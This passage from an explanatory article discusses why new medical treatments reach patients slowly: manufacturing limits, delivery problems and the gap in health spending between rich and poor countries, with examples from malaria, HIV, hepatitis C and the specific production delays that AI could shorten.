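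Dattani is more hopeful about manufacturing. Researchers once grew cells in animal serum, which is a complicated mixture, until they found that a few nutrients were enough. She suspects that other processes are also needlessly complex, and that cell therapies might no longer have to be made separately for each patient if engineers could hide donated cells from the patient's immune system. These hopes are reasonable, and AI might find such simplifications sooner. Trefethen replies that antibodies are still too expensive for some uses after decades of this kind of work, and that further savings will need big plants and years of adjustments.

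They agree that delivery is harder to solve. Dattani once tried to cure her vertigo by following online instructions for head movements, and made it worse. A nurse then did the same movements correctly, and the vertigo improved. Dattani had the right information but was too ill and inexperienced to follow it correctly. A skilled robot might have helped, but a hospital would have to trust it to hold a patient's head.

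### Poor countries and the size of the economy

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (2025) that the biggest barrier is that the world economy is too small to provide the infrastructure for transformative treatments. On this view, automating ordinary work could do more for health than applying AI to biology.

According to Dattani, annual health spending is about $12,000 per person in the United States and $90 in Nigeria. One CAR-T treatment, at a list price of more than $400,000, costs as much as a year of health care for over 4,000 Nigerians. Even if Nigeria's health spending per person doubled every year, it would take about seven years to reach the American level. Trefethen thinks complicated treatments will need economic growth.

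But economic growth can't replace research into diseases that nobody knows how to cure, and some cures fail to reach people even though they are cheap. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, although artemisinin, the basis of the standard cure, dates from the 1970s and costs little to make. Trefethen describes a child in rural Tanzania who lives too far from a clinic to get the drug in time, or whose parents buy a fake. More money would pay for clinics, and better drug inspection would help even before they were built.

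New drugs have been slow to reach poor countries, but the delay can be shortened. Effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived in 1996, yet in 2003 only about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking them. In June 2025 the FDA approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, and the first shipments reached Eswatini and Zambia five months later. Because it is given only twice a year, it suits clinics with few staff. International donors had agreed to pay for up to 2 million people over three years, a small share of those at risk. Other manufacturers have promised copies from 2027 for about $40 per person per year.

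### Which delays AI could shorten

AI could probably help manufacturing most by raising yields, because higher yields increase output without a new building. If AI helped engineers design cells that produced 10 grams of antibody per litre instead of 5, and purification kept up, supplying the 10 million Alzheimer's patients would require 8 new plants instead of 16. Each trial run would still take weeks. AI could also look for early signs of contamination and prepare the documents that regulators require whenever a company adds a supplier or a site.

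Moving production to another company could become faster too. Trefethen says this can take 18 months, $10 million and many visits for a complex product, partly because written instructions leave out practical details. Dattani suggests recording technicians with helmet cameras. An AI that had watched thousands of hours of successful runs could coach the new staff, though the companies that own such recordings may not want to share them.

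Other waits are harder to shorten. Confirming directly that a vaccine keeps for two years in a refrigerator takes two years. Regulators can approve a shorter shelf life first and extend it as results arrive, as they did for COVID-19 vaccines, but poorer countries had to refuse doses with little shelf life left.

The quickest cure to supply would be an existing drug with a new use, because factories already make it and doctors already know its common side effects. The next quickest would be a new pill that existing chemical plants can make. Researchers could use AI to look for such drugs from the start, for instance by searching for a small molecule that does the work of an antibody, as orforglipron does the work of an injected protein. This may not be possible for some diseases, such as those caused by a missing gene, which a pill can't easily replace.

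Even a cheap pill that cures a disease within months may reach only a minority of patients for years. Pills that can cure nearly everyone with hepatitis C have existed since the mid-2010s, and generic versions cost less than $100 per patient in some countries. According to the World Health Organization, only about 20% of people with chronic hepatitis C had been treated by the end of 2022, and nearly two-thirds had never been diagnosed.
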